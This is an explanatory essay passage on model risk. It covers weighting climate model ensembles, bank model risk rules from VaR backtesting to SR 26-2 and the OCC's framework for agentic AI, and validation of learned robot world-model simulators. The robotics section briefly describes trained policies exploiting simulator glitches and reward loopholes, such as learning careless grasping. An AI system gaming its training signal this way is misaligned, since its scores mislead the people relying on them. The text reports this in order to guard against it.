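The effective number of models depends on how one defines it. For 30 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the eigenvalue method gives about 8, while the earlier formula gives 3. The lower figure is more relevant to somebody who wants to know how far the average might be from reality, since an error the models share does as much harm as any other. Both methods use the models' errors in simulating today's climate, and errors in projected changes could be more or less closely related.

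### Family trees

Some of the correlation arises because building a climate model takes years, so centres often start from an existing one. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They focused on the code for the atmosphere because clouds cause most of the disagreement about future warming.

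The three largest families of models made up about 70 per cent of the CMIP6 ensemble, compared with 52 per cent of CMIP5, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's (2024) summary of the finished study. A model with a new name may therefore be closely related to several others. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, had already recovered many such relationships from the models' output alone.

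Models descended from the same earlier model do not always behave alike, however. The standard measure of a model's response is its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The six CMIP6 models descended from the British Hadley Centre's model all had similar cloud behaviour and above-average sensitivity, but sensitivities in the two largest families were spread widely around the average, partly because each centre tunes its own version.

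Models are linked by more than shared code. Research groups also read the same papers, borrow one another's ideas and evaluate their models with the same data, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Pennell and Reichler found similarities across the whole ensemble, not only between models from the same centre. A family tree of the code will miss these similarities. Models may also resemble one another because they are all approaching the right answer, which is no reason to discount them.

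### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to combine the models is to give each one equal weight, which climate scientists call "model democracy". A centre that submits six versions of its model then gets six times the weight of a centre that submits one. Suppose one family has six models with a sensitivity of 5 °C, a second has two with 3 °C, and a third has one with 3 °C. The plain average is 4.3 °C. If each family gets equal weight instead, the average is 3.7 °C.

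When Kuma and colleagues weighted the real models by ancestry, the average climate sensitivity of CMIP6 fell by about 0.25 °C, while that of CMIP5 hardly changed. Some of the apparent increase in sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 therefore came from changes in which model families were included and how many models each family had.

Another approach also takes account of how well each model performs. Knutti and colleagues proposed this weight for model i in 2017:

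wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is model i's distance from the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model, j. The sum runs over all the other models. A poor model has a small numerator. A model with two exact copies has a denominator of at least 3, so the three together count roughly as one model. The analyst still has to choose which observations to use, as well as σ_D and σ_S, which determine how much the formula reduces a model's weight for errors and for resemblance to other models.

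Weighting models by skill does not clearly improve projections. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted temperature significantly better than the whole ensemble. Kuma and colleagues cite a comparison in which weighting by performance improved the average but worsened the estimate of the spread, while weighting by independence improved both. They also warn that skill weights can favor models whose errors happen to cancel, and that diversity weights can give an outlier too much influence.

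An *emergent constraint* uses a relationship across an ensemble of models between something people can measure now and something they want to predict. Lehner and colleagues used the warming from 1981 to 2014 as the measurement. The global cooling effect of air pollution stayed roughly constant over that period, so the warming mostly reflects how strongly a model responds to greenhouse gases. CMIP6 models that warmed faster from 1981 to 2014 also tended to warm faster from 1981 to 2100, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with only 0.53 in CMIP5. Part of the correlation is automatic because the longer period includes the shorter one.

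They then weighted each model by how closely its recent warming matched the observed warming:

w = 1 / (observed trend + |model trend − observed trend|)

If the observed trend were 0.2 °C per decade, a model that matched it would get a weight of 5, and a model that warmed twice as fast would get 2.5. Even this mild penalty narrowed the spread of the CMIP6 projections and brought them closer to those of CMIP5.

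A constraint of this kind needs a physical explanation as well as a correlation. With hundreds of measurable quantities and only a few independent models, some strong correlations will occur by chance. Related models make this more likely, because six of them can look like six separate confirmations.

### The hot models

The CMIP5 models had sensitivities from about 2.1 to 4.7 °C. In the first CMIP6 results, the range was about 1.8 to 5.6 °C and the average was higher, mainly because clouds amplified the warming more in many of the new models than in the earlier ones.

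In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, based its estimate of climate sensitivity on several lines of evidence rather than on the ensemble. These were the physics of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century, climates of the distant past and emergent constraints. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a *likely* range of 2.5 to 4 °C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. The very likely range was 2 to 5 °C, and the most sensitive models lay outside both ranges.

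The IPCC based its projections of global temperature on model runs, observed warming and its assessment of climate sensitivity. For the highest emissions scenario, it projected that 2081–2100 would be 4.4 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. The 4.4 °C estimate was lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models.

Kuma and colleagues note that other parts of the report still used simple averages. Many later studies of floods, crops and health did too. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues warned that such studies could overstate the effects of climate change by giving the hot models equal weight. They suggested leaving out models whose response to rising carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's likely range, or asking what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, instead of in a given year.

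The second method works well if the local change depends mainly on how warm the world is. Lehner and colleagues tested it on global rainfall. The CMIP6 models disagreed with each other more than the CMIP5 models did when compared by year, but by the same amount when compared at the same global temperature. For temperatures over the British Isles, the CMIP6 models still disagreed slightly more. A planner using this method also needs to know when the world will reach 2 °C, which still depends on climate sensitivity and emissions.

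The IPCC judged the models against other evidence, which reduced the influence of an ensemble that nobody had designed as a sample. But the range now depends partly on how experts weighed the different lines of evidence, and readers cannot recalculate that judgement the way they could an average of 30 models.

### Whether agreement is evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded that scientists could not generally infer from agreement among models alone that a projection was likely to be true. Suppose nearly all the models project that a region will become drier. Their agreement would support the prediction if, for example, the ensemble covered enough of the plausible ways to model the climate that at least one model was probably right about it. But scientists did not build the ensemble to cover that range, and its record on similar predictions is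 short.

Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, thinks agreement among models can confirm the physics they share. Climate models differ in many of their assumptions, but they all include the physics by which greenhouse gases warm the planet. She argues that if varied models with this common core all reproduce the observed warming, and each has independent evidence for its other assumptions, then the core gains support. That support depends on the measurements behind each model's ingredients as well as on the number of models that agree.

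Agreement among climate models can be much weaker evidence if the models might share a fault. Suppose five models would all show drying if a region were going to dry, and each would have a 20 per cent chance of showing it by mistake if the region were not. If the mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together about once in 3,000 times, so their agreement is very strong evidence of drying. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that all five share a fault that produces drying whatever the truth, they would agree wrongly at least 10 per cent of the time. Their agreement could then multiply the odds of drying by at most ten, and a hundred more models with the same possible fault would not raise that limit.

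Lloyd's argument is therefore most convincing for global warming itself, where laboratory physics, past climates and the observed trend could also reveal an error the models share. Parker's doubts apply more to regional rainfall, where the models depend on similar cloud formulas and there is less outside evidence.

Roman Frigg and colleagues are more pessimistic about detailed projections. In a 2014 paper, they supposed that a simple equation correctly described the number of fish in a pond, then used a slightly different equation to forecast probabilities for that number. The forecasts were good at first, but after a few steps they gave high probabilities to unlikely outcomes. Varying the starting conditions did not help, because every run used the wrong equation. Frigg and his colleagues thought local projections for late in the century, such as those the British government published in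 2009, could fail in the same way.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that an equation chosen for its erratic behaviour shows little about climate models, which scientists use to predict long-term averages constrained by the planet's energy balance. That reply is fair for global temperature, but it is much less clear that the energy balance constrains how much rain falls on the wettest day of the year in one county.

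### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a critical review of climate science by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that models whose sensitivities differ by a factor of three give little guidance on how the climate will respond to carbon dioxide. They also argued that most models simulate too much warming in recent decades, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere, and that combining them with extreme emissions scenarios exaggerates future warming.

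More than 85 scientists published a reply of over 400 pages that September, accusing the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting the research. Hausfather had already complained that the review took a single figure from the supplement to his 2020 comparison and left out its main result, that most past projections had done well.

Some of the criticisms of the models are correct, and the IPCC made them first. Its 2021 report found that most models overestimate the recent warming of the upper atmosphere in the tropics. The models also differ widely in their climate sensitivity. But these flaws do not show that the IPCC's projections of global temperature are too high, because the IPCC had already stopped taking them directly from the models' average. The criticism applies more strongly to studies of local impacts that still weight every model equally, and to those that present the highest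 emissions scenario as the expected future.

### What CMIP7 can add

The next phase, CMIP7, is meant to supply the IPCC's next assessment. Its planners want more runs in which the modeller enters emissions and the model calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. In many earlier runs, modellers entered the concentration directly. Katzenberger and colleagues explain that entering the concentration keeps a simulation of the past close to reality but doesn't test whether the model represents the carbon cycle properly. The new runs will test this, but they may make the models disagree more, because errors in the carbon cycle will affect the simulated temperature.

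A narrower range of climate sensitivities in CMIP7 than in CMIP6 would not by itself be evidence that scientists understand clouds better. Centres might have tuned their models towards the IPCC's range, or the most sensitive model families might have contributed fewer versions. To rule out these explanations, scientists would need to compare the same families in CMIP6 and CMIP7 and check the new models' clouds against measurements that the centres had not used for tuning.

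## Controlling model risk in a bank

A bank can compare a trading model with new results every day, an advantage climate scientists lack. But the model describes people, who can change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the model. For example, a borrower who learns what raises a credit score may be able to raise it without becoming more likely to repay.

Traders who use the same model can also all react at once. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of shares and keeps its estimated loss on a bad day below $25 million. If share prices become twice as volatile, the estimate rises from $23 million to $47 million, and the bank has to sell almost half its shares to get back under the limit. If many banks use similar models and limits, they all sell at the same time, and prices fall further than any of the models predicted.

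### Value at risk and its backtest

Banks usually estimate such a loss as *value at risk* (VaR), the amount that losses should stay below with a given probability over a given period. If the daily returns on the $1 billion of shares are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the 99 per cent one-day VaR is 2.33 × 1% × $1 billion, or about $23 million. The bank should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. To avoid assuming a normal distribution, many banks apply the price changes from each of the last 500 days, say, to today's holdings and find the loss that only five of those days would have exceeded.

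VaR does not show how much a bank could lose on its worst days. A bank that insures others against a disaster with a daily probability of 0.5 per cent has a 99 per cent VaR of zero, even if the disaster would cost it $1 billion. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, therefore decided to base capital requirements for trading on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days. It kept VaR for checking the models, because anyone can count the days on which a loss exceeded VaR.

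This check is called *backtesting*, and each day with a loss above VaR is an *exception*. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct 99 per cent VaR model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Since 1996 the Basel Committee has sorted the results into a green zone (0 to 4 exceptions), a yellow zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). Under the original rules, a bank's capital for trading risk was at least three times its ten-day VaR. The multiplier rose with each exception in the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone.

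If exceptions on different days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone:

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model with a true coverage of 97 per cent produces three times as many exceptions as it should, but still has a 13 per cent chance of being placed in the green zone. Lowering the green limit to three exceptions would reduce that chance to 6 per cent, but would exclude 24 per cent of correct models from the zone. With 1,000 trading days of data, a limit of 17 exceptions would misjudge fewer than 2 per cent of models with either 99 or 97 per cent coverage. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the market may have changed by then.

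The zones also don't reflect when exceptions occur. Four exceptions in one week leave a bank in the green zone, although they suggest that its model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

### The failures of 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń, economists at the Federal Reserve, later found that large American banks' VaR estimates were very cautious before the crisis, but that exceptions during it were far too frequent and clustered. The models had passed their backtests in calm markets, but those results did not predict how they would perform in a crisis.

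Many of the largest losses came from securities backed by American mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and divide the income from them into *tranches*. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, so the senior tranche lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted.

The safety of the senior tranche therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Analysts often calculated this with the *Gaussian copula*, which David Li applied to credit risk in 2000. In its simplest form, each borrower i has a hidden score:

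Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M represents the state of the economy, which affects every borrower, and Zᵢ represents the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to produce the expected default rate. The correlation ρ determines how much each borrower's score depends on the economy.

Suppose 5 per cent of borrowers default on average, and the senior tranche loses money once more than 20 per cent default. For a very large pool, the model gives these chances of a loss:

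| Correlation ρ | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% |

An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.05 when the true value was 0.2 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200, even with the right average default rate. Recent data were of little use for choosing the correlation, because American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s.

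Banks then magnified the error by combining middle tranches from many pools in a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) and dividing its income into tranches again. With ρ at 0.1, a middle tranche that loses money once 10 per cent of borrowers default has a 9 per cent chance of a loss. If losses on 100 such tranches were independent, the chance that more than 30 would lose money would be less than one in a million. But if the pools are large, similar and exposed to the same national economy, all 100 tranches lose money in the same bad years, so the chance that more than 30 do is also 9 per cent.

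The rating agencies gave the senior tranches of both kinds of security their top rating, AAA. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a British research centre, market participants and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were company debt, senior tranches of prime mortgages or the top tranches of CDOs.

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities issued without a government-backed guarantee had lost an average of only 2.3 per cent by the end of 2013. CDOs built from the riskier tranches did far worse. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated write-downs on these CDOs, including their lower tranches, at $420 billion, or 65 per cent of the amount issued. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting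 within five years at 0.12 per cent, but about 28 per cent defaulted.

### Faulty models, misuse and incentives

A better value for ρ would have corrected only part of this. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. As lenders sold more of these loans to investors, they had less reason to consider anything about a borrower that they did not have to report to those investors. This changed how they chose borrowers, so borrowers who looked the same on paper became riskier over time. A model fitted to earlier loans therefore underestimated defaults, though it may have described those earlier loans well.

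UBS's main problem was how it used its model. The bank had bought protection against losses of only 2 to 4 per cent on some of its senior CDO tranches, but treated these positions as fully hedged. They therefore added nothing to its VaR or to the totals it compared with its risk limits, as the bank told shareholders in 2008. Better correlations in the VaR model would not have changed this, because the bank already counted the risk of these positions as zero.

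The rating agencies had poor incentives because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it developed a model specifically for their combined risks. This was also a modelling failure, but the agency had little commercial reason to correct it while business was good.

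### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert judgement as long as the output is a number.

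The supervisors define *model risk* as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, which is broader than the term's meaning in ASME's medical-device standard. Because the definition includes misuse, it would cover UBS's treatment of its CDOs even if the VaR equations had been right. The supervisors also wanted banks to consider risk across all their models, since one bad assumption, such as one about house prices, could affect several at once.

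Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Reviewers assessed *conceptual soundness*, or whether the design, assumptions and data suited the model's purpose. *Ongoing monitoring* showed whether the model still worked as conditions changed. It also included checks on the computer code, which engineers would call verification. *Outcomes analysis* compared the model's estimates with what happened, for instance by backtesting VaR. Banks also had to keep an *inventory* of their models, so that nobody could use a model the reviewers didn't know about.

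The Federal Reserve and OCC's central principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need enough separation from the developers to have no stake in approving the model, enough technical skill to find its faults, and enough authority to make others act on what they find.

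The supervisors did not think a model's users could provide this challenge alone. A trader who has to sell because the VaR comes out too high will probably complain, but has no reason to complain when it comes out too low.

### The London Whale

Less than a year later, these safeguards failed at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO). The office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. One of its traders in London took positions so large that competitors called him the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012.

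In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit too. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new VaR model for the CIO, which reduced the estimate for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million. This put the CIO back under its limit, and its traders kept adding positions. The face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

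JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied and pasted data between them. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, the right answer is 0.2/2.1, or 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet gives 0.2/4.2, or 4.8 per cent. The mistake halves every change and therefore the estimated volatility. The inquiry concluded that this had probably lowered the VaR, though the new model also differed from the old one by design.

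Anyone who recalculated a few of these changes by hand would have found the error. JPMorgan had a group whose job was to review models, but it approved this one after limited backtesting. Effective challenge was weak on all three counts:

| What effective challenge needs | What happened at JPMorgan |
|---|---|
| Incentives | The unit that wanted a lower VaR developed the model |
| Competence | The developer had never built a VaR model before |
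| Influence | Reviewers asked the CIO to automate the spreadsheets, but it kept using them without doing so |

In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published figure for the CIO's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

More backtesting might not have exposed the problem quickly, because a backtest relies on the reported daily losses. US Senate investigators found that the traders had valued their positions at unusually favourable prices, which reduced the losses they reported.

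SR 11-7 already covered nearly everything that went wrong, so the problem was how JPMorgan applied it. The formula error made matters worse, but the bank also let a unit that was over its risk limit replace the model used to measure that risk.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, the inventory and the three parts of validation, but covers them much more briefly.

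| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and "mathematical" dropped |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing in the organisation |
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
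| Backtesting of VaR | Detailed discussion | Backtesting mentioned only as one option |

The $1 billion figure comes from the law firm Orrick. Its *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) also lists early-warning measures and code checking among the subjects the agencies no longer discuss in detail.

The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules without using statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's VaR model would probably still count as a model because it was complex and applied statistical theory, even though the faulty step was simple arithmetic. A bank therefore has to classify the whole calculation rather than each spreadsheet separately.

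How much oversight a model gets now depends on its *materiality*, which combines the model's purpose with its importance to the bank's decisions. A bank can simply list an immaterial model and watch whether it becomes material. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring. JPMorgan might have claimed such a need in January 2012, when the CIO was over its limit.

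SR 26-2 is not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. In its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

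### Monitoring a model in use

Banks can backtest a VaR model every day, but a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within two years takes two years to test. Until then, a bank can at least check whether its new applicants resemble those in the data used to build the model. Many lenders use the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ (aⱼ − eⱼ) × ln(aⱼ/eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the share of applicants in score band j when the bank built the model, and aⱼ is the share now. Suppose the low-score band originally held 20 per cent of applicants and the high-score band 80 per cent, and the shares are now 35 and 65 per cent. The two bands contribute 0.084 and 0.031, so the index is about 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 indicates a serious shift. This index lies between the two, so the bank should look into what changed.

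The index compares only borrowers' scores, so it would not have revealed the change in subprime lending if borrowers' reported characteristics had stayed the same. The bank would also have needed to track early missed payments among borrowers with the same score.

Under SR 26-2, monitoring should take account of changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank can adjust its output, recalibrate it or rebuild it. Adjusting the output is quick, but if the adjustments keep growing, staff are increasingly replacing the model with their own judgement.

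### Examining generative and agentic AI

Generative and agentic systems are harder to validate and monitor. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC warned in the spring that the industry was still working out how to validate advanced AI. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework that, according to the bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is meant to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" in their normal business. The federal government now uses that term for artificial intelligence, so it includes quite ordinary software.

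The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under purpose, a bank may record what a system is for, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. This is much like stating the intended use of an engineering model, but it also covers permissions because an agent can act on its own output.

The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers based on factors such as their possible consequences and the system's autonomy, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the top tier includes real-time credit decisions, while the second includes AI-assisted underwriting, where AI helps a bank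 assess an application.

The OCC's framework treats the principles of model risk management as a starting point. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may decide how often and how independently to validate a system based on the system's consequences and how quickly it changes. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a validation report can go out of date without the bank changing anything, because an outside supplier may update the underlying model at any time.

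Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 transactions. A test of 1,000 transactions has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but if the agent handles 50,000 transactions a day, it will take about five harmful actions daily. The OCC therefore suggests monitoring rare, harmful events as well as average performance. An agent can also do harm while all its software is running normally, so banks may need to limit how fast it can act and have a tested way to stop it, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes.

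Banks can also have a person approve each action or watch the system and intervene. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC requires this person to have the expertise, information, authority and time to refuse. An employee who has to review 500 payments in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

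Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises. Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to assess themselves against the framework.

### The case for and against looser rules

Supporters of the new approach think the old one had become a paperwork exercise. Orrick reports complaints that examiners applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially to small community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from a process designed for a large trading firm, and the paperwork leaves its staff less time to check the model that matters most.

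The change is part of a wider effort to focus supervisors on serious financial risks. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes a proposal by the OCC and FDIC to raise the standard examiners must meet before formally telling a bank to fix a problem. It also reports that staff cuts have reduced the number of experienced examiners. Setting priorities makes sense with fewer examiners, but so does clear written guidance, because inexperienced examiners have less judgement to rely on.

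The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that rules written for conventional statistical models suited language models badly. It objects that the agencies removed those rules without replacing them, although examiners would still ask banks how they tested their AI. The OCC's November framework partly answers that objection for the banks the OCC supervises. The piece also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law's definition of a rule includes some non-binding guidance, so the finding did not make SR 11-7 legally enforceable.

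A more serious worry is whether the people who check the models are independent enough. SR 26-2 still calls for independent challenge, but adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how a bank organises its risk management. That is true in principle, since a separate department can still do poor work, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model even though they were in a separate group. But reviewers have more influence over a profitable trading unit if they can warn that examiners will object. Under SR 26-2 they can do so only if the problem is serious enough to be unsafe or unlawful, and by then the bank may already have lost the money.

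The argument for lighter rules is therefore much stronger for a community bank than for one with a large trading business. The $30 billion threshold reflects that difference, but the promise not to criticize banks for ignoring the guidance applies to the largest ones too.

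## Testing simulators used to train and assess robots and vehicles

A robot or driverless vehicle can injure someone while people are still learning how far to trust it. Real trials also tie up machines, and people have to reset the scene after each one. Developers therefore do much of their training and testing in simulators, which are environment models that calculate what the machine's sensors would detect and what would happen when it acted. The program being trained or tested, which roboticists call a *policy*, turns camera images and other readings into the machine's next movement.

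### Written physics and learned video

To make a conventional simulator, programmers write equations for motion, friction and contact, and build a digital copy of each object. Engineers can verify such a simulator with the methods they use for any other solver. But building the scenes is slow, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to describe with equations.

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict what happens next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind made by further training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. Given the current view from four cameras and the robot's next planned positions, it generates the next few video frames. The robot's control policy responds to those frames with new movements, and the cycle repeats. To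 test the robot with an unfamiliar object, the team edits the object into the first image instead of building a digital copy of it.

Nobody wrote equations for the scenes that a world model trained on recordings generates, so its output has no exact solution to converge to and no order of accuracy. Engineers also have no solver to compare it with, as they do for a learned surrogate that replaces one.

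Many video models start from random noise and remove it in a series of sampling steps, and using fewer steps saves time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. With only two sampling steps, a policy called Octo ranked above one called OpenVLA in some of the world models, the reverse of their order on real robots. One numerical check that remains is to run a model again with more steps, which can expose this kind of error, much as a finer time step does in a solver. This shows only whether the output has stopped changing, so nearly all the evidence that the output resembles reality has to come from validation.

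### Why policies find a simulator's errors

Suppose a hundred versions of a policy all succeed in 60 per cent of real attempts, and the simulator's estimate for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a developer chooses the version with the highest simulated score, it will appear to succeed about 72 per cent of the time, but only because the simulator overestimated it the most.

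A simulator's errors have a stronger effect in training than in assessment, because training repeatedly adjusts the policy towards whatever scores well. The world models that *DreamTrue* (2026) used for comparison sometimes showed a completed task after the gripper had failed to grasp the object. A policy trained in such a model could learn that careless grasping works. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, adds that policies may exploit visual glitches, loopholes in the reward and mistakes about when a task has ended. It concludes that a world model with these faults may still be useful for ranking policies over short episodes, but is unsafe for training them autonomously.

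Policies can exploit errors in physics simulators too, but an engineer may be able to find and correct the faulty contact equation. A neural network has no such equation, so developers usually change its training instead. For example, *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data, so that the network is trained on what happens when a grasp goes wrong.

Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it will not reveal errors it learned there. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) give the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and will still score well when tested in it.

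### Running the same policies in simulation and reality

To test a simulator, developers run the same policies in it and on real machines, from matching starting positions, and compare the results. Suppose four policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 48% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is high, at 0.96, even though the simulator underestimates success by an average of 12 percentage points and ranks B and C in the wrong order.

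Roboticists measure ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, they find every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. They then average these values over all the policies, so a perfect ranking has an MMRV of zero. Here the simulator misorders only B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4, or 0.05.

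A developer who only wants to pick the best policy can tolerate a large simulator error if it is the same for every policy. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) shows formally that the ranking of two policies depends on the difference between the simulator's errors for them. But someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use needs the success rate itself, which a shared error would distort.

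The correlation also depends on which policies the developer tests. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, r is about 0.97. If the success rates are closer together, with a standard deviation of 5 points, r falls to about 0.71 for the same simulator. A simulator that easily separates good policies from bad ones may therefore be little help in choosing between two recent versions of a good one.

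The number of policies matters too, because a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct. For eight, the chance is about one in 40,000.

### How well learned simulators have done

The Google DeepMind team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. The team then took the best version and changed the background, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or substituted an unfamiliar object. The world model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble. Across these conditions, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation (r) of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

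The comparison had several limitations. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so it was hard to tell them apart. The world model had difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, so the results are weak evidence about longer tasks.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. It compared six policies on the same 90 real sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. But this was an easier test, because the world model received each policy's recorded actions and the policy never had to respond to the generated images. The recorded actions may also reveal the result, since a robot that reaches for the same cup twice, for example, probably missed it the first time.

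A high correlation can also hide errors among the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two world models with eight policies, running each policy 300 times in the world model and 300 times in a conventional simulator that stood in for reality. The new model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. The older one still had an r of 0.91, but it underestimated the three best policies badly:

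| Success in the conventional simulator | Success in the older world model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy came last of the three, so a developer who relied on the older model would have chosen the wrong one.

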